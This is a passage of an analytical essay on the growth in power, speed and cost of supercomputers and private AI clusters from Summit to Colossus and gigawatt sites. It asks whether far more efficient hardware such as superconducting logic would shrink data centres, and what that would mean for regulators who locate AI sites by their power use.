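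When two machines are closer in speed, which one ranks higher can depend on the test. The table gives results from June 2026 for Japan's Fugaku and two newer machines, HPC7 of the Italian oil company Eni and CHIE-4 of the Japanese company SoftBank.

| Machine | Linpack (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | Mixed precision (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, 2020 | 442 | 16.0 | 2,000 |
| HPC7, 2026 | 572 | 5.95 | 4,300 |
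| CHIE-4, 2025 | 135 | 3.76 | 3,300 |

HPC7 overtook Fugaku on Linpack after six years, but it is less than half as fast as Fugaku on the data-heavy HPCG benchmark. CHIE-4 is faster than Fugaku only in mixed precision.

Precision matters even more for phones. In 2023 Apple advertised a phone chip whose AI unit could do 35 trillion operations a second, almost matching the Earth Simulator's 35.9 teraflop/s. But the AI unit works on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while the Earth Simulator's result is for 64-bit numbers. A climate model that needs 64-bit arithmetic would have to run on the phone's ordinary processor cores, which are far slower.

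Phones also can't sustain their highest speed for long, because they have no fan. At 1.6 gigaflop/s, an iPad 2 takes about four minutes to solve the largest system of equations that fits in its memory, while the Earth Simulator's Linpack run lasted more than six hours.

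## 2019 to 2026: private AI clusters pass the government machines

AI developers, like phone makers, have little use for 64-bit arithmetic. In early 2019 the leading machine for AI training was still a government supercomputer, Summit at Oak Ridge. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit in 16-bit arithmetic.

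### A dataset of 500 AI supercomputers

Companies seldom submit such machines to the TOP500. A Linpack run takes the computer and its engineers away from paying work, and the result would show competitors how large the machine is. Pilz and colleagues therefore compiled their own list. They define an AI supercomputer as a set of AI chips on one campus that is at least 1 percent as fast as the largest such machine of its time. They ran web searches covering each 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025, used a language model to extract machine names and chip counts from the results, and checked these by hand. The list has about 500 machines. They fitted their growth rates to the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating.

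The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes 43 percent of Meta's H100s (Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024), less than 4 percent of Google's own AI chips, and none of Apple's H100s. Large machines are harder to miss, and the dataset has a plausible machine for about half of the 25 largest training runs. The growth rates depend on large machines, so they are probably more reliable than you would expect from the low coverage.

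| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to March 2025 | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 2.5-fold | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34-fold | 1.25 to 1.43 |
| Speed, company machines only | 2.7-fold | 2.5 to 2.9 |
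| Speed, public machines only | 1.9-fold | 1.6 to 2.2 |

The speed of AI machines grew 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency 1.34-fold, which implies that their power grew about 1.9-fold a year, close to the 2.0 that Pilz and colleagues fitted separately. On a logarithmic scale, better efficiency accounts for about a third of the growth in speed, and extra power for the rest. For the first-ranked TOP500 machines from Tianhe-2 to LineShine, efficiency accounted for about four fifths. Efficiency improved at similar rates in both groups, 34 percent a year for AI machines and 29 percent for the TOP500 leaders, so AI machines grew faster mainly because their owners bought more chips and more electricity.

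The Linpack speed of the TOP500 leaders grew about 1.5-fold a year from Summit to El Capitan, compared with 2.5-fold for the AI machines.

Over six years, the difference between 2.7-fold and 1.9-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of eight. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The true shift may be larger, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do. Unlike weapons laboratories, companies can raise money from customers and investors. Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to a cycle in which investment paid for larger machines, the machines produced more capable AI systems, and those systems attracted customers and more investment.

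### From Summit to Colossus

The table tracks the leading machine in the dataset. Power here is the peak demand of the whole facility, including cooling, and costs are in 2025 dollars.

| Leader | Date | AI chips | 16-bit speed (exaflop/s) | Power (MW) | Hardware cost ($ million) | Watts per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2019 | 28,000 | 3.5 | 13 | 200 | 65 |
| Sunway OceanLight | June 2021 | 108,000 | 6.0 | missing | missing | missing |
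| Frontier | June 2022 | 38,000 | 14.4 | 40 | 600 | 67 |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | June 2024 | 25,000 | 24.3 | 40 | 900 | 44 |
| Colossus | March 2025 | 200,000 | 198 | 300 | 7,000 | 43 |

Between early 2019 and March 2025, the leader's speed grew about 1.9-fold a year and its power about 1.7-fold, both slower than the fitted trends for the top ten. The starting point affects these rates too. The leader in early 2019 was Summit, which dates from 2018, and Pilz and colleagues found that several large machines of 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend.

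Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit and needed 23 times the power, so it was only about 2.5 times as efficient. By the measure of rebound used for earlier machines, the extra power was about 38 times the possible saving, a rebound of 3,800 percent. The rebound is so large that efficiency probably had little to do with the decision to build Colossus, whose owner wanted a much larger machine and could pay for it.

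The 300 megawatts are an estimate. Pilz and colleagues multiply each chip's maximum rating by 2.03 for the other equipment in the cluster and by 1.10 for cooling and power conversion. An H100 has a rating of 700 watts, so

700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 × 200,000 chips = 313 megawatts

They estimated power in this way for 85 percent of their machines. On an earlier web page, Epoch AI put Colossus at 280 megawatts.

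### Sites of about a gigawatt

Since Colossus opened in 2024, the record for computing power at a single AI site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The lead also changes often, whereas Tianhe-2 led the TOP500 for three years. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, became the most powerful AI site in June 2025. Microsoft's Atlanta site overtook it in October, New Carlisle regained the lead in December, and Meta's Prometheus passed it in February 2026.

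In November 2026 New Carlisle was also the largest site by power, at about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, at about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The figures for the three sites cover computing equipment but not cooling. Adding Epoch AI's usual cooling allowance for Amazon would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 megawatts. The order of the three is uncertain, because Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It works from permits, company statements and satellite images, and sometimes infers a site's power from visible cooling equipment.

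Colossus 2 and Abilene had the most computing power of any sites in November. ITPro puts their combined total at 2.12 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Together they have 1,770 megawatts, or about 835 watts per H100-equivalent. Colossus needed about 1,420 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling, so the newer sites use about 40 percent less power for the same computing. Efficiency therefore kept improving at roughly the rate Pilz and colleagues found, while the power of the largest site more than tripled in 20 months.

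From their trends, Pilz and colleagues had expected a 1-gigawatt site in June 2027, so New Carlisle was ahead of their forecast. Microsoft plans 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin by 2028. If the same trends continue, a machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that anyone could get that much power in one place. They expect companies to spread training over several sites instead.

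### Comparing AI sites with the TOP500

New Carlisle's equipment can draw up to 1,037 megawatts, about 25 times the 42.2 megawatts that LineShine averaged while running Linpack. For machines with both peak and Linpack figures, Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was about 1.5 times the power during Linpack. If that ratio holds for LineShine, New Carlisle's peak power is about 16 times LineShine's.

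LineShine is also a single computer, whereas an AI site may not be. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no fast network connects them. Some of the chips may be running models for customers while others train a model. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company machines from 2019 to 2025 were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A run that needed a tenth of Colossus would draw 30 megawatts, about as much as El Capitan. That probably understates the power of a large run, because Pilz and colleagues counted each machine's speed at its fastest precision, often 8-bit. A run in 16-bit arithmetic would need about a fifth of Colossus, or 60 megawatts. Developers also reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 across several sites, so the power of one site isn't an upper limit for one model.

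Speeds are even harder to compare than power, because they depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Oak Ridge's new machine Lux has a peak of 0.317 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 in 8-bit and 40 in 4-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Its 4-bit peak is 126 times its 64-bit peak. LineShine is about ten times as fast as Lux on Linpack, but comparing Lux's 4-bit peak with LineShine's Linpack result would make Lux look 18 times as fast.

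Microsoft's Eagle allows a rough estimate of Colossus's Linpack speed, because Eagle uses the same H100 chips and Microsoft did submit a Linpack result for it. Eagle's 8-bit peak is about 52 times its Linpack speed. At the same ratio, Colossus would reach between 7 and 8 exaflop/s, about 3.5 times LineShine's speed. It would probably do somewhat worse, since larger machines lose more time to communication. But Colossus would very likely have led the TOP500 by a wide margin in 2025, even on a test that doesn't suit AI chips especially well.

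### Watts per dollar at Colossus and El Capitan

Colossus cost almost 12 times as much as El Capitan and needed 10 times the power that El Capitan drew during Linpack, so the difference in spending could explain the whole difference in power. Colossus needed about 43 watts per thousand dollars of hardware, compared with about 49 for El Capitan, but El Capitan's figure excludes cooling. Converted to peak facility power using Pilz and colleagues' method, El Capitan would need about 50 megawatts, or 83 watts per thousand dollars. The conversion may overstate the power, because it would give Summit 18 megawatts when the dataset lists 13. Still, Summit and Frontier are at 65 to 67 watts per thousand dollars in the table above, well above the two company machines.

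The likely reason is the price of chips. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Oak Ridge got Summit's GPUs for close to half price and that companies have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as the national laboratories have. A buyer who pays half as much for the same chip gets twice the watts per dollar. Differences in efficiency seem to matter less. El Capitan is slightly more efficient than Colossus, with 22 percent of its 16-bit speed and about a sixth of its power.

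The cost of Colossus is the least reliable number in this comparison. Pilz and colleagues expect 90 percent of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the truth. If Colossus cost only $2.3 billion, spending would still account for about three quarters of the difference in peak power, on a logarithmic scale. Its watts per dollar would apply to any large cluster of H100s, because its power and cost are both calculated by multiplying the number of chips by fixed factors, and the number of chips cancels out.

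Despite these problems, it is fairly safe to conclude that Colossus needed far more power than El Capitan because xAI spent far more money, and that it would have needed even more if the same money had been spent at a laboratory's prices. Company budgets have since grown further. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, plans to invest over $74 billion in two campuses (Qazinform, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*, 2026), more than the price of 120 El Capitans.

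### The TOP500 of November 2026

The TOP500 list of November 2026 had 27 new machines, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The Next Platform counted 45 a year earlier, and the percentages in ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) imply about 47 for November 2023. The November count hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, while AI companies were already building quickly, and then fell by 40 percent in a year.

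TOP500 attributes the drop to a shortage of memory and other parts, which explains a sudden drop better than a gradual loss of interest in the list does. But ServeTheHome had already noticed waning interest among submitters in 2023, and the count doesn't show whether the missing machines were never built or were built but not submitted.

The TOP500 authors also cite an estimate that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They describe a shift "from capability systems to capacity systems". A capability system is built to solve a single problem that smaller machines can't, while a capacity system runs many smaller jobs. The description fits sites that mostly serve customers, but fits training less well, because a large training run also needs many thousands of chips working on one problem.

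The combined Linpack speed of the 500 machines on the list is still growing slowly. It rose 4.4 percent in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Colossus alone could have delivered nearly two fifths of that total in early 2025, by the rough estimate based on Eagle.

### What governments have done since 2025

American laboratories have started to share machines with the companies that make their chips. Lux is the first of two computers in a $1 billion deal between the Department of Energy and chip maker AMD. About half of its computing time goes to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme, launched by executive order in November 2025, that uses AI to speed up science. The rest is available to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

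Lux has over 4,000 GPUs. At 8-bit precision, it is as fast as about 10,000 H100s, which makes it a twentieth as fast as Colossus and about one percent as fast as Colossus 2 or Abilene. The government's share is half of Lux. Oak Ridge expects its next leadership supercomputer, Discovery, in 2028.

European governments have mostly kept to publicly owned research machines. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) reports that two new ones, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden, entered the top 50 that month. NVIDIA counts 35 machines in development across Europe that use its chips, though this is a supplier's count and the machines vary widely in size.

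Other governments have backed sites on the scale of the largest private ones. The Epoch AI dataset lists several planned campuses with mixed public and private ownership, including a 1-gigawatt campus in France and up to 500 megawatts of capacity for the Saudi company HUMAIN. The largest is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is building it and will run it with American companies. Its planned capacity is nearly five times New Carlisle's, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the full campus before 2030.

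## Does the record predict what frontier AI would do with new hardware?

Each new hardware substrate reduced the size and power needed for a given computing capability, but buyers of the largest computers used the gain to get more speed, and their machines kept filling large rooms and whole buildings. AI developers also want more speed. The argument from history is that if a new substrate made computing 100 times more efficient, they would therefore build machines about 100 times as fast, and their sites would stay as large as they are now.

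Cases such as the IBM 7090, which did the 709's work on far less power, are good evidence for the claim about fixed capability. The evidence for the claim about the largest computers is weaker.

### Three changes of substrate

Since ENIAC, leading computers have changed substrate only three times. Accelerators don't count as a fourth change because they were a new design that used the same CMOS transistors. The table compares a leading machine from before each change with one from after it.

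| Change | Before | After | Power before and after (kW) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes to discrete transistors | one AN/FSQ-7, 1958 | Stretch, 1961 | about 500 to 100 | 0.2 |
| Discrete transistors to bipolar chips | Stretch, 1961 | Cray-1, 1976 | 100 to 114 | 1.1 |
| Bipolar chips to CMOS microprocessors | Cray-1, 1976 | ASCI Red, 1999 | 114 to 850 | 7.5 |

Speed rose with all three hardware changes, but power rose substantially only with the change to microprocessors. If ENIAC is used as the tube machine, power after the first change would be 0.6 to 0.8 times what it was before, depending on which figure is used for ENIAC. Leading scientific computers then used less power than a SAGE site for about four decades. Even if power had risen all three times, that would be weak evidence, since a fair coin comes up heads three times in a row one time in eight.

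Networking, as well as transistors, contributed to the growth after 1993. Microprocessor machines were networks of separate computers, so a buyer could add cabinets without slowing the clock or overloading a shared memory. AI clusters are already built this way. If a new kind of hardware also works in a network, the long flat period from ENIAC to the Cray-1 is a poor precedent for AI. The best precedent is then the change to microprocessors, which is only one case.

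The record also has a selection problem because it covers only the leading machines. Suppose ten laboratories buy machines with a new kind of chip. Nine keep their old speed and cut their power by 90 percent, while the tenth orders ten times the speed and uses as much power as before. Only the tenth machine would appear in the record, although most buyers used the new chips to save electricity.

Comparing successive machines bought by the same buyer avoids this problem, but the results are mixed. Livermore replaced its 709 with a 7090 and saved about 100 kilowatts. The Air Force had a transistor computer for SAGE but kept running tube machines. Oak Ridge used GPUs to make Titan ten times as fast as Jaguar with about a fifth more power. The American weapons laboratories bought Sierra, which drew slightly less power than Trinity, and then El Capitan, which drew four times as much as Sierra.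 The buyer's needs and budget mattered as much as the hardware.

### Why AI developers might respond more strongly

A company can pay for a larger machine from revenue or investment, while a national laboratory depends on annual funding from Congress. Glenn Lockwood predicted that exascale data centres of 50 to 60 megawatts would be the last of their kind, and he expected "no public appetite to keep doubling down", DCD reported. By November 2026 the largest AI site had nearly twenty times that capacity.

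AI training can also use much more computing. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Supercomputing officials have described similar needs. Marc Manheimer ran a superconducting computing programme for IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. His 2016 slides, in NIST's *National Strategic Computing Initiative Seminar Program*, include the line "Our appetite for computing is unlimited!" But Benhari and colleagues studied the use of four research systems, including Fugaku, and found that all of them were underused at times. They argue that a centre whose machine is persistently underused has no need to upgrade it. An AI company with idle chips, by contrast, can train a larger model or serve more customers.

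The most direct evidence is what limits AI developers now. According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI designs its own chip for performance per watt because it is short of data-centre power, not money or floor space. The newsletter also quotes Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, as saying, "If you have 1 gigawatt of power, then throughput per watt is revenue". A company in this position would use more efficient chips to do more computing with the same gigawatt, a rebound of 100 percent.

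Suppliers expect this too. Snowcap Compute, a start-up that designs superconducting chips, promises large energy savings, but its chief executive told reporters that "performance sells", according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025).

### Why the response might be weaker

ASCI Red drew 0.85 megawatts, and LineShine draws 50 times as much. The largest AI site already has about 1,037 megawatts of capacity, so the same growth would take it to about 52,000 megawatts, more than a tenth of average electricity demand in the United States. Pilz and colleagues project 9,000 megawatts for 2030, and they say even that is as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial facility uses. They expect power to limit growth before money or the supply of chips does.

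Some places reached their limits on data centres much earlier, a problem supercomputer buyers rarely had. DCD reported in 2022 that Ireland, Singapore and Amsterdam had in effect paused approvals of new data centres, and that data centres in West London had reserved so much electrical capacity that large housing projects might not get a connection.

These limits make another 50-fold rise in a site's power unlikely, but they don't give a developer any reason to use less power than a site can already supply. A company that has paid for a gigawatt connection and a cooling plant saves little by leaving them idle, just as Oak Ridge had little reason to leave Jaguar's plant half used when it built Titan.

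Falling returns could give AI developers a reason to stop increasing the computing used for training. Suppose every tenfold increase in training computing improves a model by the same amount. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 more units, and going from 10 to 100 takes 90 more for the same improvement. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of both steps, but at some size the next step may no longer earn back its cost. Nobody knows where that point is, and it depends on what customers will pay for better models as well as on the technology.

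A new substrate may also be scarce or expensive at first. If so, the amount developers can buy may limit the size of their machines.

### A substrate 100 times more efficient

Power equals spending times performance per dollar, divided by energy efficiency, so an efficiency gain alone doesn't determine the power of the next machine. At Colossus's ratio of 43 watts per thousand dollars, the hardware for a 1,000-megawatt site would cost about $23 billion. The table shows what could happen to such a site if a new substrate were 100 times as energy-efficient. Spending, performance per dollar and performance are multiples of today's values.

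| Case | Spending | Performance per dollar | Performance | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Price-performance improves as much as efficiency | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price-performance improves less | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Price-performance improves less, and spending rises | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price-performance doesn't improve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

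If price-performance also improves 100-fold, a developer with a fixed budget gets 100 times the performance while using the same power. If it improves only tenfold, the same budget buys a computer that uses 100 megawatts, and keeping power use constant would require spending ten times as much, or about $230 billion.

The change from the 709 to the 7090 suggests that performance per dollar may at first improve less than performance per watt. The 7090 was five times as fast as the 709 and cost about 10 percent more, so its performance per dollar was about 4.5 times as high, while its performance per watt was 17 to 24 times as high. At fixed spending, power use would have fallen by about three quarters or more. Over longer periods, the two measures have improved at more similar rates. From the Cray-1 to El Capitan, inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew somewhat faster than performance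 per watt. A new kind of hardware could therefore reduce the power use of leading machines for some years, until cheaper production let it rise again.

This also limits what we can conclude from the present shortage of power. OpenAI may be short of electricity today, but if its chips became 100 times more efficient and only ten times cheaper for the same performance, it would run out of money long before it had bought enough of them to use a gigawatt.

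The response also depends on how strongly demand reacts to price. Economists measure this by elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, buyers keep their spending constant when the price of computing falls. With a higher elasticity they spend more, and with a lower one they spend less. If price-performance improves by a factor p, efficiency by a factor g, and the elasticity is e, then

performance is multiplied by p^e

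power is multiplied by p^e / g

With p and g both at 100, an elasticity of 0.5 gives ten times the performance for a tenth of the power. An elasticity of 1.5 gives 1,000 times the performance for ten times the power and ten times the money. If p is 10 and g is still 100, power stays constant only if the elasticity is 2.

The elasticity of demand for computing is probably much lower than the recent growth of AI machines suggests. Pilz and colleagues found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold. If the lower price had caused all the growth in performance, the elasticity would be about 3.3. But AI systems also became more useful in those years and attracted more investment, so developers would have bought more computing even at constant prices.

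The formula no longer applies when chips are scarce. Suppose factories can make only enough of the new chips to give one site five times its old performance. The new machine then draws

5 × 1,000 megawatts / 100 = 50 megawatts

however much the developer is willing to spend, because extra money raises the price of the chips and not their number. The developer would probably keep the old machine running, as Oak Ridge did with Titan for about a year after Summit started. It would then have six times its old performance and draw 1,050 megawatts. Scarce chips would therefore leave the largest sites as easy to see as before, even though most of the developer's computing power now came from a small machine.

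### Superconducting logic as an example

Superconducting logic is a useful test because researchers have published power estimates that include refrigeration. Its switch is the Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors. As Soloviev, Klenov and colleagues (2017) explain in *Beyond Moore's technologies*, current crosses the barrier without resistance up to a critical value, above which the junction switches briefly and passes on a tiny voltage pulse. In the most common designs, a pulse during a clock period means one and no pulse means zero.

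Each switch uses about 2 × 10^-19 joules, and superconducting wires carry the pulses with almost no loss. But in early circuits, the resistors that supplied the current used about 60 times as much power as the switching did. Newer designs reduce or avoid that loss.

The circuits work at about 4 kelvin, or −269°C, so a refrigerator has to remove all their heat. The least power that physics allows it to use, for each watt of heat it removes, is

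(room temperature − cold temperature) / cold temperature

With a room at 300 kelvin and liquid helium at 4.2 kelvin, this comes to about 70 watts. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021) gives 74 watts, which fits a temperature of 4 kelvin. It also reports that the best real refrigerators need less than 400 watts, and that the most efficient tend to be those that remove the most heat.

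In *Energy-Efficient Superconducting Computing* (2013), Holmes, Ripple and Manheimer studied concepts for machines of 1 to 1,000 petaflop/s that could use commercial refrigerators. They found these machines could compete on energy if the components, including new kinds of cold memory, met specific goals. IARPA's *Cryogenic Computing Complexity* gives estimates for machines of two sizes, and Manheimer later compared a machine of a third size with Titan. The table adds three CMOS machines, whose power figures exclude cooling.

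| Machine | Speed (petaflop/s) | Power (kW) | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting concept, IARPA | 1 | 25 | 40 |
| Superconducting concept, NIST | 20 | 80 | 250 |
| Superconducting concept, IARPA | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Titan, 2012 | 17.6 | 8,209 | 2.1 |
| El Capitan, 2025 result | 1,809 | 29,690 | 61 |
| KAIROS, 2026 | 3.05 | 46 | 66 |

Manheimer's concept was about 117 times as efficient as Titan, close to the 100-fold gain in the scenarios. It also needed only about 200 square feet (19 square metres), compared with 4,350 for Titan. But CMOS machines kept improving while superconducting computers remained concepts, and Manheimer's concept is only about four times as efficient as El Capitan. The efficiency of leading machines doubled about every 2.1 years between 2009 and 2019, and at that rate CMOS would catch up in a little over four years. IARPA's smallest concept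 had an efficiency of 40 gigaflop/s per watt, compared with only 3.2 for the most efficient machine in use in 2013 (AIwire, 2013). KAIROS, a university machine in 446th place, is already more efficient than that concept, even if cooling adds 50% to KAIROS's power use.

More recent estimates for AI are much higher. In *The need for sustainable hardware*, the Belgian research institute imec describes a stack of 100 boards that would do 20 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. It would give off 1 kilowatt of heat at low temperature and need about 500 kilowatts in total. That is 40 teraflop/s per watt, about 60 times as much as Colossus.

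The 500 watts of electricity for each watt of heat are a cautious assumption, but the 1 kilowatt of heat may be too low. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a related imec design in which a unit that multiplies and adds two numbers has about 8,000 junctions. If each junction switched once per calculation at the typical energy, 20 exaflop/s would produce about 16 kilowatts of heat. To reach 1 kilowatt, only about one junction in 16 could switch, or each switch would have to use much less energy. The calculations would then use the whole kilowatt, leaving no energy for memory.

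Kundu and colleagues modelled speed but did not publish a power breakdown. They found that 64 superconducting processors would train language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s. This assumes each processor can read 16 terabytes a second from main memory, 34 times the design's baseline. With less bandwidth, the processors would spend more of their time waiting for data.

Memory is a problem on the chip too. By imec's figures, a superconducting memory cell takes up almost 90 times the area of a cell in 5-nanometre CMOS. Superconducting logic makes up for some of its low density with a 30-gigahertz clock, but a faster clock doesn't help a chip store more data.

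The Star reports that Snowcap expects its chips to deliver 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, after accounting for the power used in cooling. Two of Snowcap's founding scientists, Anna and Quentin Herr, worked at imec and co-wrote the 2024 paper, so this figure isn't independent support for imec's estimates. At recent rates, CMOS would take roughly 10 to 12 years to improve 25-fold, so the gain would matter a great deal if Snowcap achieved it soon.

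Nobody has built a superconducting processor that could replace an AI chip. In 2016 Manheimer reported working test chips with 144,000 junctions, and said that no commercial factory could make circuits as complex as his programme needed. He put the technology "only four orders of magnitude" behind CMOS, while *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) put the gap in integration at five. Snowcap plans to produce test chips with customers at the end of 2026, according to eeNews Europe's *Snowcap raises 23m for super cooled computing*. *Zeptojoule Computing*, a set of thesis defence slides from MIT, warns that superconducting logic has "a long history of promises" and that going from devices to data centres is a big leap.

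If the technology works, it may favour large machines. IARPA's 100-petaflop/s concept is 100 times as fast as its smallest one but draws only eight times the power. All About Industries' *Superconducting digital technology revolutionizes AI and machine learning* reports a model in which superconducting systems use less energy than conventional ones only from tens or hundreds of petaflop/s upward. A chart in slides published by the chip-industry association SEMI (2021) seems to show the power advantage growing from 7-fold to 124-fold as systems get larger. Microprocessors spread from desktop computers to leading machines, but superconducting chips would probably have to start in data centres, because a small user couldn't run the refrigerator efficiently.

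Large here means large in computing power. Imec estimates that a machine with a tenth of Colossus's 16-bit speed would need half a megawatt. All About Industries compares such a data centre to a shoebox, and the commercial refrigerators it mentions are the size of three server cabinets.

### Finding large sites by their power use

An authority that searches for AI sites through electricity records or satellite images of cooling plants has to choose a power level above which it investigates. The fastest machine that could stay below that level is given by

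largest unnoticed performance = power threshold × energy efficiency

If an authority looked only for sites that draw at least 100 megawatts, a machine as efficient as Colossus could reach about 66 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a third of Colossus's speed, without being noticed. If hardware became 25 times as efficient, the limit would be about 1,650 exaflop/s, or eight times Colossus's speed. With the efficiency imec estimates, it would be 4,000 exaflop/s, or 20 times Colossus's speed. To keep the limit at 66 exaflop/s in that case, the authority would have to look for sites that draw about 1.7 megawatts, as much as roughly 1,400 households. Many ordinary factories and office buildings use that much.

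Improvements in existing chips are already weakening this method. The energy efficiency of AI machines improves by about 34 percent a year. At that rate, the power needed to match Colossus's performance would fall from 300 megawatts to 100 in less than four years, and to 5 in about 14. A sudden switch to hardware as efficient as imec estimates would deliver those 14 years of progress at once, leaving regulators little time to adjust their thresholds.

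Even if the argument from history holds for AI, it is only partly reassuring. An authority could still use power consumption to find the leading developers' sites, but not to find everybody with a dangerous level of computing, because that level would stay fixed while the power needed to reach it fell. After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, another group could match today's best site on 10 megawatts.

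Even the leaders may become harder to find if they spread a training run over several sites, as Pilz and colleagues expect. Ten 100-megawatt sites are less conspicuous than one 1,000-megawatt site. More efficient hardware could reverse this, since a developer that can fit its whole training run into one site has less reason to accept slow connections between sites.

A new substrate would leave other traces. If only a few factories could make superconducting chips, an authority could count the chips as they left the factory and require buyers to register them. It could do the same with large helium refrigerators, which have few other buyers. This would work best while production was still small. Snowcap says its chips can be made on standard 300-millimetre wafers with ordinary factory processes, which means many more factories might eventually make them. Registration rules would have to set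 limits in operations per second at a stated precision, because a limit in megawatts would become looser with every improvement in efficiency.
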